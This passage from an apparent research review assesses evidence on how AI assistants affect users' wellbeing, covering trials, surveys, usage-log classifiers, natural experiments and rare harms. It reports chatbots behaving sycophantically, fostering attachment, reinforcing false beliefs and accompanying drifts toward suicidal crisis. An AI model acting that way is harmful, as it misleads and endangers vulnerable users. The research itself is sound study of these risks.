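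Attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking model, at a strength of about 0.5, and weaker at the maximum. A trial that compared only the two extremes would have missed that peak. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one additional person would come to want the AI more while liking it less. This pattern resembles early dependence, but the trial didn't show that it damages people's lives.

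People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether emotional conversations were harmful or political ones beneficial, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. The political group did better than the single-session group, and the emotional group did about the same. But the researchers recruited the single-session group for a separate study and didn't randomise people between the two studies. The near-zero effect of a month of emotional conversations is therefore less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

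*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied how readily GPT-4o agreed with people. In the longest of its five studies, 1,364 US adults had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version, or had no AI conversations. People given the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the neutral version, an effect size of 0.20. They also became almost as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask close friends and family. They spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no different.

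These results probably show sycophancy near its worst. The researchers chose topics in which the person was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that agreement could do damage. They also took a second step to remove any remaining validation from the neutral version's replies. Ordinary assistants are more agreeable than this neutral version, so switching from an ordinary assistant to a sycophantic one would probably have a smaller effect.

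Letting users choose a personality may not help much. In another of the five studies, 500 people tried all three versions unlabelled, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who preferred it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Paying people to stop

Most people who might join such a trial already use an assistant, so one option is to take it away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did this. Its design came from social media research, in which economists paid people to deactivate Facebook and compared them with people who kept using it. The trial ran between May and July 2026 with 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

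Half of the participants gave up AI assistants for 14 days and half for one day. The one-day group did a shorter version of the same task, which makes the purpose of the study less obvious and gives people less reason to drop out when they learn their assignment. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. People who complied for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, while the one-day group received $5.71.

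Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with giving it up for a day. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. The two-week group also met more people in person and reported more social support. Mood, broader wellbeing and time spent working didn't change detectably. When asked how their social lives had changed, 42% of the two-week group reported little or no change, and 8% described asking people for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI.

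Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, even though people could use AI again. Some may have formed new habits, and the two-week group reported using AI less. But only 66% of the one-day group answered this survey, compared with 76% of the two-week group. If lonelier people were more likely to drop out of the two-week group, or less lonely people were more likely to drop out of the one-day group, the difference would look too large. The survey at the end of the two weeks had a similar gap, with 74% of the one-day group and 86% of the two-week group completing it. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for dropout during the two weeks and got similar results, but reweighting can only correct for differences they had measured.

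Participants also knew what they had given up, and some may have expected to feel closer to people without it. The researchers chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, and small effects that only just reach significance often shrink when others repeat the study. The trial also provides little evidence about support use. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial raises the possibility that practical use makes people slightly lonelier because they ask ChatGPT for things, such as a recipe, that they would otherwise ask a relative for.

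### Three ways to randomise existing users

Researchers can encourage people to use an assistant for support, pay them to stop, or give them different versions of it. Each method measures the effect on different people, so the results can differ even if every trial is sound.

In this invented example, 1,000 people use ChatGPT. 200 regularly use it for support, 100 would start if someone encouraged them, and 700 wouldn't use it for support either way. The 200 have let some friendships lapse, and support use lowers their WHO-5 wellbeing scores by 2 points. The 100 who would start have nobody to talk to, and support use would raise their scores by 4 points.

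An *encouragement trial* would show a 4-point benefit for people who start because of the encouragement. A *paid-abstinence trial* would show that regular users gain 2 points by stopping, if the damage reverses quickly. A company could cite the first result to promote support use, and a critic the second to restrict it, both accurately. A *behaviour-variation trial* might show that regular users lose only 1 point with a version that more often suggests calling a friend, but it would not show that they would be better off using neither version.

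Researchers could study what happens as support use spreads by showing a random half of participants how to talk through a worry with an assistant, then leaving them free to ignore the idea. None of the trials described here worked this way, because those that provided a chatbot also told people how often to use it. This encouragement design preserves people's choice, but it may change few people's behaviour, and the number of people who have never used an assistant for support is shrinking. Encouraging distressed people to confide in a chatbot is also hard to justify before anyone knows that it is safe. Researchers could instead encourage regular users to talk to a friend, which would test whether steering people away from support use helps them.

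Paying people to stop using AI comes closest to testing what a regulator considering a restriction needs to know, and it changes behaviour much more than encouragement does. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 81% of those in the two-week group who completed the final survey fully complied. Even if the other 19% had used AI as normal, the trial would need only about 1.5 times as many people as with perfect compliance. Encouragement that shifts use by 40 percentage points would require 6.25 times as many. Detecting an effect of 0.1 with paid abstinence would take about 2,400 people per group, before allowing for dropout. At the rates Zhao and colleagues paid, payments to participants would total at most about $310,000.

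The choice of participants matters even more. If the researchers recruited all 1,000 users in the example, the 2-point gain among 200 people would average out to 0.4 points, or 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 40,000 people per group, even with perfect compliance. If they recruited only people who already used ChatGPT for support, the effect would be 0.1 standard deviations, and 1,600 people per group would be enough.

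Asking people to stop using an assistant also removes its help with tasks such as spreadsheets and letters, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of losing support. A company could instead run a trial in which consenting users kept their assistant but it declined to discuss personal problems for a month. Researchers would have to check whether participants took those problems to a rival product, and exclude people in crisis or with no other source of help. Any trial that pays people to stop will miss some of the most attached users, because they will refuse the money. A two-week break may also be too short to reverse the effects of two years of use.

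Behaviour variation is the easiest design for a company to run. Everyone keeps access, and people don't need to be told which version they have, so expectations are similar in both groups. The company can also run it for months under ordinary conditions, whereas Kirk and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues had to ask participants to chat on a schedule. It is the right design for deciding how an assistant should respond to someone who is lonely, but a regulator who wants to know whether people are better off with the assistant at all needs one of the other two designs.

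### The results side by side

| Trial | Participants and length | What the researchers varied | Main result | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Text or voice, and kind of topic | Small differences in loneliness and dependence, after adjusting for use | No group without a chatbot |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults, one conversation | Personal problem or hobby | No lasting difference in wellbeing | Says nothing about repeated use |
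| Kuta and colleagues | 147 adults analysed, three weeks | ChatMind, ChatGPT or no chatbot | Depression fell more with ChatGPT on one of two scales | Small sample and high dropout |
| Li | 296 students, two weeks | Chatbot, human peer or journal | Loneliness fell more with a peer than with the other two | Could miss a small benefit from the chatbot |
| *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* | 60 Afghan women | GPT-4 with or without supportive instructions | Too small for a precise estimate | Can detect only very large effects |
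| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, four weeks | How relationship-seeking the model was | More attachment, no detectable change in wellbeing | No randomised group without repeated AI use |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults, three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or none | Less satisfaction with social life under the sycophantic version than the neutral one | Topics chosen to make agreement risky |
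| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users, two weeks | 14 days or one day without AI | Slightly less loneliness without AI | Mostly practical use |

In the larger trials, a few weeks of moderate use had little effect on average wellbeing. Effects on relationships and attachment were easier to detect, though still small. The one sizeable benefit, the fall in depression with ChatGPT, comes from one of the smallest trials. If that benefit were real and typical, the larger trials might have been expected to show some improvement in mood too, but most of them compared one AI conversation with another and so could have missed a benefit common to all AI conversations. A large trial comparing ordinary support use with usual habits would resolve this.

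### From GPT-4o to current models

Most of these trials used GPT-4o or its smaller version, which newer models have since surpassed. The exception is the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which participants gave up whatever assistants they were using in mid-2026. How well the older results apply to newer models depends on whether they came from features of the specific model or from how people respond to any chatbot.

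Results about the content of replies are the least likely to last, because a company can change that content with its next release. Luettgau and colleagues measured the rate of harmful advice for only one version of GPT-4o with one set of instructions. Anthropic reports that it halved sycophancy between two models.

Li's result should last longer, because most of the likely reasons for it have to do with people rather than models. A better model still can't invite a student to a party, and students may continue to show chatbots little empathy, however well the chatbots write. Newer models might hold people's interest for longer, though, which could make them more comforting or take up more of the time people would have spent with friends.

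It is harder to predict whether better advice would have changed the result of Luettgau and colleagues' trial. Most people followed GPT-4o's advice, so reluctance to follow it can't explain the lack of benefit. A more capable model could do better if the advice was too generic to help, but it would probably fail too if one conversation is too little to improve someone's marriage or health.

Memory is another difference, since many assistants can now draw on months of earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history after every conversation, and Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o only background details and questionnaire answers. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model with memory of earlier sessions. Participants noticed the memory, but their emotional and social health didn't change. That trial lasted only four weeks, so it can't rule out effects from an assistant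 that can draw on a year of conversations.

Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how relationship-seeking they were, and found that the average rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a strength of 0.28 in the steering experiment, not far below the 0.5 that produced the most attachment. Researchers could score a new model the same way and predict its effect on attachment from the experiment's results. The prediction would be rough, because those results come from a single model and newer ones may be warm in different ways.

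A *bridging trial* would directly check whether evidence from an old model applies to a new one. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of the two models and repeat the original measurements. If the results are similar, the older evidence probably still applies. Ruling out a difference of more than 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,700 people per group, before allowing for dropout. The old model also has to be available, which companies don't guarantee for their own products. The weights of Llama-3.1-70B are public, so researchers can keep using it as a fixed comparison as long as they have the hardware to run it.

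## Learning from surveys, usage logs and natural experiments

Surveys and company records can cover a year or more of ordinary use, while the longest trials of general assistants ran for four weeks. They can also include people trials leave out, such as the psychiatric patients Kuta and colleagues excluded. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of thousands of patient records that included cases of chatbots reinforcing false beliefs.

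Nobody assigned the people in these studies to use an assistant or go without one, so each study is only as reliable as its method of accounting for why people use AI.

### Daily use and depression

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. About 10% used AI at least daily, and 32% of these daily users scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, compared with 26% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it. This difference is about 0.16 standard deviations, which is too small for an individual to notice.

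Personal use was associated with higher scores, but work and school use were not. This pattern would appear if using AI for support harmed people, but also if unhappy people took their problems to AI. The survey didn't ask what people talked about, so "personal use" could mean asking for a recipe or talking about a bereavement. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also raised this omission. Perlis and colleagues accept that their data are consistent with causation in either direction, or with neither causing the other.

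Futurism describes a survey of 5,663 adults in six European countries, in which users of "chatbot friends" had poorer mental wellbeing in every country. Distressed people may be more likely to turn to chatbots in all six countries, so repeating the correlation doesn't show that chatbots worsen wellbeing.

The American team then tried a *target trial emulation*, in which researchers write down the trial they would like to run, including who could join and when follow-up would start, and imitate it with existing data. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used survey waves from June 2024 to January 2025 to compare people who used AI at least several times a week with people who used it less. The difference between the groups in later PHQ-9 score change was −0.18 points (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59).

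That interval excludes an average effect as large as the one-point gap in the other survey, which suggests that much of the gap reflects who uses AI. But only 16% of the original participants returned for follow-up. The researchers also grouped people by how much they already used AI, so their starting scores would already include any earlier harm.

Perlis and colleagues conclude that AI use is unlikely to worsen depression in most US adults. This is reasonable for AI use as a whole, but only some of that use is for support. If three in ten frequent users turned to AI for support and AI use affected nobody else, the interval would still allow an average rise of about 2 points among the support users.

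### Which came first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

A *panel* study questions the same people repeatedly, so it can examine which changes came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the panel had 2,149 members and was surveyed four times, four months apart. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of people had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

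In its simplest form, the analysis of a panel like this uses two equations:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness

Lonely people may turn to chatbots, and chatbots may also make people lonelier. The first effect makes d positive. The second makes b positive, because among people who were equally lonely in April, those who used chatbots more will be lonelier in August.

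Permanent differences between people can still distort b. Some people are always lonelier than others and use chatbots more, and a single answer in April measures their usual loneliness imperfectly. Researchers can compare each person with their own average across the surveys, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as upbringing or temperament.

Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, and that increased use predicted further isolation. They measured isolation with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, lonelier people again turned to chatbots, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots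 Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes this difference to social connection being a more stable trait that is harder to change. That is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory, and the result on the single question could also be partly due to chance.

Comparing people with themselves over time doesn't remove the effects of factors that change during the year. In this invented example, chatbots have no effect on anyone, and isolation is scored from 1 to 7.

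| Group | Chatbot use in April | Isolation in April | Isolation in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people whose partners have just fallen ill | 3 days a week | 3 | 5 |
| 80 people with no such change | None | 3 | 3 |

The 20 people start asking a chatbot about the illness and their fears in the week of the diagnosis. Friends are still visiting, so they don't feel isolated yet. By August, caring takes up their evenings. A panel survey would show that chatbot users became 2 points more isolated than non-users who had started out equally isolated. Because the chatbot use came first, it would seem to have caused the difference.

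Folk and Dunn anticipated this problem and asked about major events such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that these events did not predict more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the result. Slower changes could still explain it, such as a relationship that deteriorates for months before the breakup that someone reports in a survey.

The panel also combined activities that could have opposite effects. In another experiment by Dunn's group, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it than people who had an unrelated exchange with AI. Using AI this way may reduce isolation, while chatting to an assistant instead of calling a friend may increase it. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, treated seeking advice, conversation,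 programming and translation as separate uses. Asking about each use separately also helps check for confounding. If translating documents predicted later loneliness as strongly as conversation did, the link would probably be due to the sort of people who use ChatGPT heavily.

### OpenAI's view from inside ChatGPT

Surveys rely on people's memory of their use, but companies have records of it. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published this work alongside the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. Some reports give a figure of nearly 40 million interactions, which probably refers to the roughly 36 million classifier decisions, about 12 per conversation.

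The study focused on ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode because the researchers expected speech to encourage emotional use. They classed anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any one day as a "power user", then followed these users and compared them with a random sample of voice users.

The clearest finding is that emotional use was spread unevenly. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The top tenth had emotional content in their conversations regularly, and a few people had it in more than half of them. A trial with a few hundred ordinary participants might include hardly anyone who uses an assistant this way, so logs are the best way to count them.

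The study provides much less evidence about wellbeing. The survey questions were mainly about how people saw ChatGPT, such as whether they considered it a friend, and included no standard scale of mood or loneliness. Linking survey answers to the logs could therefore show that people who called ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations with it, but not whether they were worse off. Only about 400 people completed the survey and had mostly English conversations. All respondents had chosen to answer a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

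Phang and colleagues also found that for most power users, the share of conversations with emotional content stayed level or fell over time, while for a small number it rose. This is mildly reassuring, but people entered the power-user group on a day of unusually heavy use, perhaps during a bad week, so some decline would be regression to the mean. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model's behaviour or events in users' lives caused the increases.

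### How classifiers label conversations

A *conversation classifier* is usually a language model instructed to answer a fixed question about a transcript, such as whether the user is seeking support. It lets a company study millions of conversations without employees reading them. OpenAI's set had five broad classifiers, including ones for loneliness and dependence, and 20 narrower ones, such as whether the assistant used a pet name. The narrow classifiers ran only on conversations that a related broad one had flagged. This saved computing, but if the broad classifier missed a conversation, the related narrow ones never checked it.

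One version of OpenAI's method labeled a whole conversation if the classifier flagged a single message, which made long conversations more likely to be labeled by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, independently of one another, this method will wrongly label 5% of five-message conversations and 39% of fifty-message ones. Heavy users could then look more emotional because they talk for longer. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this, and for the main ChatGPT data they classified each conversation as a whole.

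Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) shows both the method and its limits. The company began with about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. One classifier removed requests to write content, such as stories and blog posts. Another sorted the rest into types, such as coaching and companionship, leaving 131,484 "affective" conversations. The 2.9% estimate comes from this count.

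Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports how often Claude's labels matched those of human raters on 100 conversations. Agreement was 93.9% on whether a conversation was content writing, 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back, and 84.3% on the type of affective conversation. These figures are respectable, given that a conversation about a bad manager can be advice, coaching and counselling at once. But users had chosen to share these conversations, for example by sending feedback, so the sample may be easier or harder to label than most conversations.

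A classifier with high agreement can still miscount something rare. If it detects 90% of affective conversations and labels 2.9% of all conversations affective, the true share depends heavily on how often it mislabels non-affective ones.

| Other conversations wrongly labelled affective | True share of affective conversations | Labelled conversations that are really affective |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% | 100% |
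| 1% | 2.1% | 66% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 32% |

If a classifier mislabels 2% of ordinary conversations, raters who check 100 of them have a 13% chance of finding no mistakes. Researchers who want a reliable count need to check either thousands of conversations or separate large random samples of those the classifier flagged and those it didn't.

Classifiers also miss relevant conversations. Anthropic had Claude separately judge which conversations were emotionally significant to the user, and 14% of those fell outside every affective category. Many were requests for medical information, which Anthropic deliberately excluded. Someone frightened by a lump may want comfort as much as facts, but this definition would leave them out. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a newer study of conversations in which Claude might weaken people's judgement or control, reports that its first-stage filter kept almost 90%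 of the moderate and severe cases. The cases it missed would distort the results if they differed from those it kept.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will name something every time, however trivial. Researchers should therefore always offer an option such as "nothing notable".

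### Why a happier ending isn't a better life

Anthropic also measured how users' tone changed during affective conversations. A classifier rated their messages from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and the company compared the first three messages with the last three. On average, users ended slightly more positive than they began, although no change was the most common result.

The classifier's accuracy was 92.4% on film reviews but only 67.6% on tweets, which it had to sort into three categories. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, so what the classifier measures is a bigger concern. Its instructions were to judge how people expressed themselves and ignore the subject, with "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. If a suicidal person grew calmer after deciding to die, the classifier would count that as an improvement.

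People also usually open with the problem and close with thanks or practical questions about what to do next, so their language would become more positive even if they felt the same. Anthropic mentions this possibility in a footnote. The analysis also excluded conversations with fewer than six user messages, so it missed anyone who gave up early because the replies were making things worse.

Even a real lift in mood may only return people to how they felt before they brought up the problem. A rise during the conversation is therefore compatible with the immediate drop in wellbeing that Luettgau and colleagues found. For example, a woman might feel dreadful as she describes her debts, then recover a little as she makes a plan. The logs would record only the recovery, even if she logged off less cheerful than if she had talked about gardening.

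Anthropic says these shifts may not be lasting emotional benefits, but it finds the absence of clear downward spirals reassuring. That is reasonable for typical single conversations, but the study didn't follow individual users or examine extreme use, so it couldn't have detected a spiral that takes three months. In later research on personal guidance, Anthropic suggested interviewing people some time after they receive advice, which would at least show what they did next.

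### When access changes for everyone

In a *natural experiment*, an event outside users' control changes their access to an assistant. Researchers don't randomise access, but the event affects people regardless of how they feel that week, which removes the main source of confounding. Each kind of event requires its own assumption.

| Event | Comparison | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Users' mood during the outage and at the same hours in other weeks | Nothing else that affects mood happens at the same time |
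| Model withdrawal | Changes among users of the withdrawn model and among users of other models | Both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount |
| Age restriction | People just below and just above the age limit | Nothing else that matters changes at that age |
| Staggered launch | Changes in places that have the product and in places still waiting | Both sets of places would otherwise have changed by the same amount |

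Research on outages and withdrawals relies largely on users' online posts. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* treats the worldwide ChatGPT outage of December 2024 as a natural experiment, but its evidence comes from Reddit discussions, which show emotional attachment and practical reliance among people who cared enough to post, not how the average user felt. An outage also lasts only hours, so even perfect data would mainly capture inconvenience and craving. The randomised trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which loneliness fell slightly over two weeks, is better evidence about longer absences.

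The most prominent withdrawal involved GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after a backlash, and scheduled the end of developers' access for February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) collects users' reactions, including one from a user "in full grief mode". Some people evidently did grieve, but posts can't show how common the grief was or how long it lasted. Grief at losing the model also doesn't show that these people had been better off with it.

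A survey already running when GPT-4o was withdrawn in August 2025 could have compared that model's regular users with people who preferred other models. This comparison assumes that wellbeing in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful because GPT-4o's regular users may have been lonelier and their wellbeing may already have been following a different trend. A second comparison is between free and paying users, since only paying users got the model back. Similar results from both comparisons would be more convincing than either result alone.

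In an earlier case, Replika suddenly removed erotic roleplay from its app. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) uses the change to study how users reacted and how it affected their mental health. Replika removed the feature worldwide, so researchers could not compare the moods of Replika users who lost it with those of users who kept it.

Age limits allow a sharper comparison in principle. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI restricted under-18s to two hours of chat a day and then ended open-ended chat for them by 25 November 2025. Users just under 18 lost access while those just over 18 kept it, and the two groups are otherwise much alike. Many people also leave school or home around 18, so researchers should check whether any difference in wellbeing between these age groups existed before the restriction. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports a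 bioethicist's warning that abruptly losing a chatbot might itself put attached teenagers at risk, so an early rise in distress among younger users could reflect withdrawal more than the effect of living without the product.

Restrictions change behaviour less than their wording implies. When Australia banned under-16s from social media, only about 27% of affected 14- and 15-year-olds complied, according to a survey of 507 teenagers described by the Becker Friedman Institute. If a chatbot ban changed use by 27 percentage points, a study would need about 14 times as many people as it would if everybody complied.

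Australia planned the evaluation of its social media age limit in advance. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* describes a study that surveyed more than 4,000 children aged 10 to 15, each with a parent, before the law took effect and three months later, with further rounds planned for up to two years. All of these children are below the age limit, so comparing their answers over time could confuse the law's effects with those of growing up or the school year. Surveying children in another country on the same dates would help separate these effects.

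Staggered launches provide a comparison group. Suppose a company gives its assistant long-term memory in one country in March and in another in September. Between February and August, the average WHO-5 wellbeing score rises from 58 to 59 in the first country and from 57 to 60 in the second. A before-and-after study in the first country alone would suggest that memory raised scores by 1 point. But scores in the second country rose 3 points without it, so the *difference-in-differences* estimate of the effect is 1 − 3, or −2 points. The company could make the comparison much more trustworthy by randomizing the launch order across many regions.

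Researchers also apply this calculation to users who choose for themselves when to start, which makes the assumption much harder to defend. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Reddit users who took up companion chatbots with similar people who had not, then compared how each group's posts changed. The chatbot users' posts focused more on other people and expressed more emotion and grief, but also contained more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching can only account for differences visible in earlier posts, so it would miss a bereavement that someone had told nobody about and that led them to install the app. People may also write about loneliness more openly after practising with a chatbot, without being any lonelier.

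### Getting at the data

Companies hold almost all the records these studies need, and they decide what to publish. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that researchers complain that no independent source can corroborate the companies' accounts. One response is the AI Observatory, a public platform that gathers and analyses real conversations. But public collections tend to overrepresent casual use, and if they contain only transcripts, they lack information on how people fared afterwards, as the companies' own studies do.

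Companies sometimes invite outside researchers to study their internal data. OpenAI's chief economist proposed such a joint study to the Harvard economist David Deming after hearing him present his research, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). These collaborations add expertise, but the company still chooses the researchers and the topic.

In 2026 Anthropic tested a more independent arrangement with teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations on Anthropic's servers. The researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. Their contracts let them publish unflattering findings and limited Anthropic's review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the conversation groups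 in each study, mainly to avoid revealing ways to bypass its safeguards. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

Anthropic says the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. The outside teams tested their questions on a public set of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data. Anthropic dropped one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording was at fault. The company also picked partners it already knew and made the final decision on what to share.

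The larger problem for measuring wellbeing is that the pilot took a new random sample for each study and didn't follow anyone over time. The Oxford group found that Claude's warmth and people's positive feelings tended to occur in the same conversations. Warm replies may cheer people up, or cheerful people may get warmer replies, and researchers can't tell which from separate snapshots.

In *data donation*, users export their own conversations and give them to researchers, who then don't need the company's permission. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, recommended that companies build tools for this and that lawmakers protect users' right to do it. But donors can't consent for the other people they discuss, and a year of conversations about a marriage contains a great deal about the other spouse.

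Researchers can study support use without reading the conversations. An independent team could ask a random sample of users for permission to combine their survey answers with a summary of their use. The company would run the classifiers on its own servers and produce weekly figures for each volunteer, such as the number of support conversations and how many took place after midnight. A third organisation would use a code to match the figures to the surveys, which would keep depression scores from the company and transcripts from the researchers. The contract could include the same publication rights as Anthropic's pilot.

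Asking permission can bias the sample, since the people who confide most in an assistant may be the most likely to refuse. Phang and colleagues nevertheless hold that users should know about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and opt in to it. This would also apply when a company randomizes the order of a launch to run such an experiment. The company can show how large the problem is without identifying anyone by publishing the average number of support conversations among people who agreed and among people who declined.

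## Counting rare and serious harms

An assistant can improve average wellbeing while badly harming a few people. Suppose a million people use one for support and their WHO-5 scores rise by 2 points on average, but 100 of them attempt suicide who otherwise wouldn't have. Even if each of those 100 people lost the full 100 points on the scale, they would lower the average by only 0.01 points. Researchers therefore have to count such events separately.

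Ordinary trials are too small to measure rare harms. The extra risk in the example is 1 in 10,000, so we would expect only 0.1 additional suicide attempts in a trial that gave 1,000 people the assistant. Researchers also take sensible precautions to protect participants, but these make an assistant look safer than it is in ordinary use. Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment, and Luettgau and colleagues had a second model block harmful replies.

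### What zero events can rule out

The *rule of three* gives the highest rate of an event that is still plausible when nobody in a study has had one. If the true rate is p, the chance that none of the n participants has the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues had 981 participants. If none of them had suffered a particular event, the true rate could have been anywhere from zero to about 0.3%, or 3 million per billion users. That upper limit applies only to four weeks of similar use by similar people, and only if the researchers would have noticed the event. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 participants without a single case.

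Most serious events also happen to people who don't use an assistant, so a large trial will record some in both groups. Detecting an increase from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 people per group, before any allowance for dropout or low use. For rarer events, researchers have to rely mainly on records of ordinary use.

### Which events to count

An *adverse event* is any harm that occurs while a person is using a tool or taking part in a trial of it, whether or not the tool caused the harm. The definition leaves out the cause because the person who records an event often can't know it, and several puzzling cases may later form a pattern. Investigators judge whether the event was *serious* (for example, fatal or requiring hospital admission), *related* to the tool, and *expected*, meaning a known risk.

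| Event | What to count | What could distort the count |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal acts | Deaths, attempts and preparations, with suicidal thoughts recorded separately | Deaths look like dropout if nobody checks |
| Worsening symptoms | A rise of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7 | Some people get worse in any group |
| New or reinforced delusions | A fixed false belief that began or grew firmer during use, in a clinician's judgment | Role play and unusual spiritual beliefs can look similar |
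| Severe dependence | Failed attempts to cut down, with lost sleep, work or contact with people | Heavy use for work is not dependence |
| Delayed care | Postponing, refusing or stopping treatment after a chatbot's advice | Some people would have avoided care anyway |

The timing of harms matters as well as their number. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes after losing sleep and withdrawing from other people. A record of only the hospital admission would miss the period when somebody could have intervened.

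### People in difficulty and people harmed

The largest published counts come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Per billion weekly users, those shares equal 1.5 million, 700,000 and 1.5 million people, with some overlap between the groups.

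These estimates date from when GPT-5 was the default model, and OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable. Chakarian (2026) writes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that the company has since released its first report on teenagers' use.

OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms from its detection system to find enough of the real cases. If the system wrongly flagged 0.07% of users, those users would make up nearly half of the 0.15% that OpenAI reported as planning suicide.

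Even a perfect count would measure how many people were in difficulty, not how many ChatGPT had harmed. A man who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan may have made the plan before he opened the app, and the reply may persuade him to call a crisis line. The count would rise if more people came to trust ChatGPT with such thoughts, even if the conversations were saving lives.

To judge whether the numbers are unusually high, researchers need a *background rate*, meaning how often the same thing happens without the assistant. Surveys usually ask about the past year, so researchers have to convert the results to weekly rates. Suppose 1% of adults plan suicide at some point in a year. If each person's planning lasts eight weeks, 0.15% of adults will be planning in any given week (1% × 8/52), the same as OpenAI's figure. If it lasts one week, the background rate is only 0.02%, and OpenAI's figure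 is about eight times as high. The comparison also depends on how many people tell ChatGPT about their plans and on how its users differ from other adults in age and health. Researchers therefore can't tell from OpenAI's estimate whether its users are at unusual risk.

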